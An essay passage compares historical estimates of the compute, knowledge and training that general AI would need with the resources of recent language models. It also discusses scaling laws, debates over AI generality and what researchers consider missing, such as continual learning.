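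Turing's worst error was about speed. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably already fast enough. A computer doing a thousand operations a second, which is faster than the one at Manchester, would take about three years to generate one token with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Turing's plan for a child machine, with rewards and a second, faster channel for information, has held up much better than his numbers. Developers now train a model on text first and use rewards afterward. DeepSeek's engineers used this method to train separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. But Turing was wrong to expect that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is more than 100,000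 times as long.

Minsky's count is the hardest to compare, because nobody can list the facts in a neural network. Controlled experiments published by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in 2024 allow a rough check. They found that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. If each fact takes 100 bits, Minsky's million facts would fit into 50 million parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had 124 million, and its writing often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. GPT-2 may not have learned the right facts, so this doesn't prove Minsky wrong. But it suggests that most of the resources go into learning how to use facts rather than storing them.

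Good's 1962 estimate looks excellent partly because of luck. His range was roughly $550 million to $55 billion in today's money, wide enough that it was very likely to include the right figure. He was also pricing the parts of one artificial brain, whereas the $5 billion paid for a year of experiments on rented chips. He deserves more credit for two ideas about design. He expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", and current chips do thousands of operations at once. He also thought that training could strengthen the useful connections in a large random network, which is close to how a modern network starts and learns.

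Moravec came close on the computing power needed to run a model. A slower model would need less, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need only about 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second at the speed of human speech. The comparison slightly favours the models because they don't have to control a body. The hardware is also larger than the calculation implies. Kimi recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerator chips because the model runs more efficiently when fast links connect many of them.

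But Moravec's figure left out training. A computer built in 1998 and performing his 10¹⁴ instructions per second could have run a general-purpose model, given enough memory, but it would have taken about 3,000 years to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro and nearly 160,000 years to train Grok 4.

### In what sense are the models general?

A model uses the same parameters for every task, whereas GPS needed a new hand-written table for each subject. K3 has no part built specifically for chip design or astrophysics, but it has done work in both. In one 48-hour run without human help, it designed a small chip that worked in simulation. It also reproduced an astrophysics result in about two hours by reading more than twenty papers and writing over 3,000 lines of code. Kimi estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks.

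General-purpose systems have uneven abilities. K3 got 93.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions but solved only 23 per cent of a set of difficult visual puzzles, even with five attempts at each. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Epoch AI points out that the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, with few tasks running in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

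Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that general intelligence had already arrived. They compared the models of the day to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that had serious faults but was already general-purpose. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed in 2025. They divided human cognitive ability into ten areas and gave GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent overall, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Better models have appeared since, but the result shows that whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on the definition, since a person who could not form new memories would be badly disabled but could still be intelligent.

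Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people are specialised too and can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that no finite system can be best at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory.

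This repeats the universality argument of the 1950s and still doesn't define "enough." Turing described machines competing with people in purely intellectual fields, and by that standard the models of 2026 are largely general. They are less general if a machine must also learn on the job for years, as employees do.

### Brain-based estimates after Moravec

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, carried on Moravec's approach with a different method. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he counted connections between neurons:

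100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

This figure is 200 times Moravec's for the same brain. Twenty of the chips in Denain and Wu's formula would reach it at peak speed, and would rent for about $40 an hour. Kurzweil thought hardware that matched the brain was necessary but not sufficient. He expected researchers to learn how to program it partly by studying the brain, which the engineers who built language models hardly needed to do.

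In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more careful report that estimated training separately. She wanted to know when AI would become "transformative", meaning that it would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's work. Cotra based several guesses about training on the brain. The lowest was that a machine could learn with about as much computation as a person's brain uses while growing up. A billion seconds, or 32 years, at 10¹⁵ operations a second comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest was that training would need as much computation as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, around 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted the guesses, added forecasts for chip prices, spending and better methods, and arrived at a median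 date of 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that estimates drawn from biology were almost useless for predicting when AI would come. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody concludes that general AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the same was true of computing power, because a machine with a different design will use it differently. If he had to name a direction for the error, he thought Cotra's date was too late.

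The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky publicly criticized the long timelines that Open Philanthropy had promoted. Defenders answered that the report's checkable forecasts had been more accurate than rival ones. Cotra had expected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. The defenders also pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and had guessed in late 2022 that general AI would take surprisingly long. One defender claimed only that the report's method, though poor, was better than the alternatives, and a critic asked whether that was enough reason to rely heavily on it.

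Evidence since 2020 partly supports both sides. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about ten times as much compute as Cotra's lowest estimate, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, but economic growth has not sped up tenfold. That estimate was therefore too low, at least for the methods people used. Her higher estimates remain untested. Even if training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, the largest run would not reach 10⁴¹ FLOP until about twenty years after Grok 4.

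Cotra's assumption about how fast methods would improve has held up less well. She assumed that improvements would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed by a factor of four, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Yudkowsky's objection gives a reason to expect this kind of error, since the computing needed depends on the design and people keep changing the design. But the rate of improvement is an input to Cotra's model, so a reader who accepts the model can put in the faster rate and get an earlier date.

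### Scaling laws

Designers now have something Michie lacked in 1973, a measured relation between resources and one kind of result. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts the token that actually comes. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this one:

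Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a network and too little text.

DeepMind had already built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The group used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on nearly five times as much text:

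Gopher: 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 after rounding

The formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla, the smaller model, which also scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad set of exam questions. By the same formula, Gopher was trained on too little text, so adding parameters would hardly have helped. A designer who had asked only how large the network must be would have misjudged what the system needed.

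The formula also shows how much computing further improvement takes. Giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the text requires a hundred times the computing and lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which halves the distance to the floor. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14 per cent to 16 per cent. These figures are best read as an illustration, because Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues got noticeably different constants when they refitted the data in 2024.

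In 2023, OpenAI reported the most impressive prediction of a large model's loss from smaller ones. Its engineers fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict its final loss on code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. No early designer could have made such a prediction. I. J. Good had passed on a warning that experiments with small neural networks may be very misleading about large ones, which turned out to be wrong for loss.

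A model's loss can fall smoothly while its success at a task rises sharply. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 12 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. To predict this rise, the designer has to know how many steps the task takes and which of them the model finds hard. OpenAI also reported a task on which earlier models had got worse with size, until GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well. The task was to judge whether a bet had been wise after being told how it turned out.

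The formula also covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused more on the later stages. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. The size of the training run alone would have been a poor basis for ranking these models.

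### What do designers think is still missing?

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", but he gave no figure for what the design would need. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Altman called it generally intelligent but said it still lacked something important. His main example was that it did not keep learning from what it encountered after release. The two statements are consistent if he thought he knew how to add that ability, though he didn't say how.

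LeCun thinks more text and larger language models will not produce human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which are systems that learn to predict what happens in their surroundings. His argument rests partly on how much data a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. A large model trains on about as much text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that machines must learn from sight as well as text. A child does get a lot of data through the eyes, but much of it is repetitive, and people born blind grow up just as intelligent.

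Another of his arguments has held up poorly. He reasoned that if a model has a small, independent chance of going wrong at each token, the chance that a long answer stays correct shrinks towards zero. With one error per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. K3's 48-hour chip design could hardly have worked if models behaved this way. Models can test their work and fix mistakes they notice, so an error at one token need not make the final answer wrong.

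Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also objected in a September 2025 interview that language models imitate what people write, have no real goal in the world and do not learn from what happens to them. His objection about goals is weaker now that developers train models with rewards for solving problems, but the one about learning is still strong. K3 can work with a million tokens of notes and documents in its context, which partly substitutes for memory, but its parameters stay fixed. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model would keep learning while in use, as something for the future.

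Ilya Sutskever helped create OpenAI's early models and now runs his own laboratory. In November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. He said this mainly because models generalise far worse than people do, which is consistent with the 100,000-fold gap between the amounts of text that models and people read. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years.

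Hassabis's view falls between Altman's and the sceptics'. He wants to push scaling as far as it will go, but thinks general AI may also need one or two breakthroughs as large as the biggest of the past decade. He has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weak points. Like McCarthy's estimate of 1.7 Einsteins, his depends on breakthroughs and is no easier to date, though he gives about even odds of general AI by 2030.

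Continual learning comes up repeatedly in these statements, which makes it the best candidate for a missing requirement. The statements are not independent findings, because the people who made them read and answer one another. They also have companies or research programmes that depend on their answers: when they made these statements, Altman was raising money to build larger computers and LeCun to pursue a different approach.

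Anthropic plans to get the missing ideas from AI systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems. The company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Parts of this are already happening elsewhere. An early version of K3 did most of the work of speeding up the low-level code that K3 runs on, so even the labour that went into the model is no longer easy to state in person-years. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. How much it needs depends on how much each improvement adds to the next, a number Yudkowsky could not supply for his seed AI in 2000.
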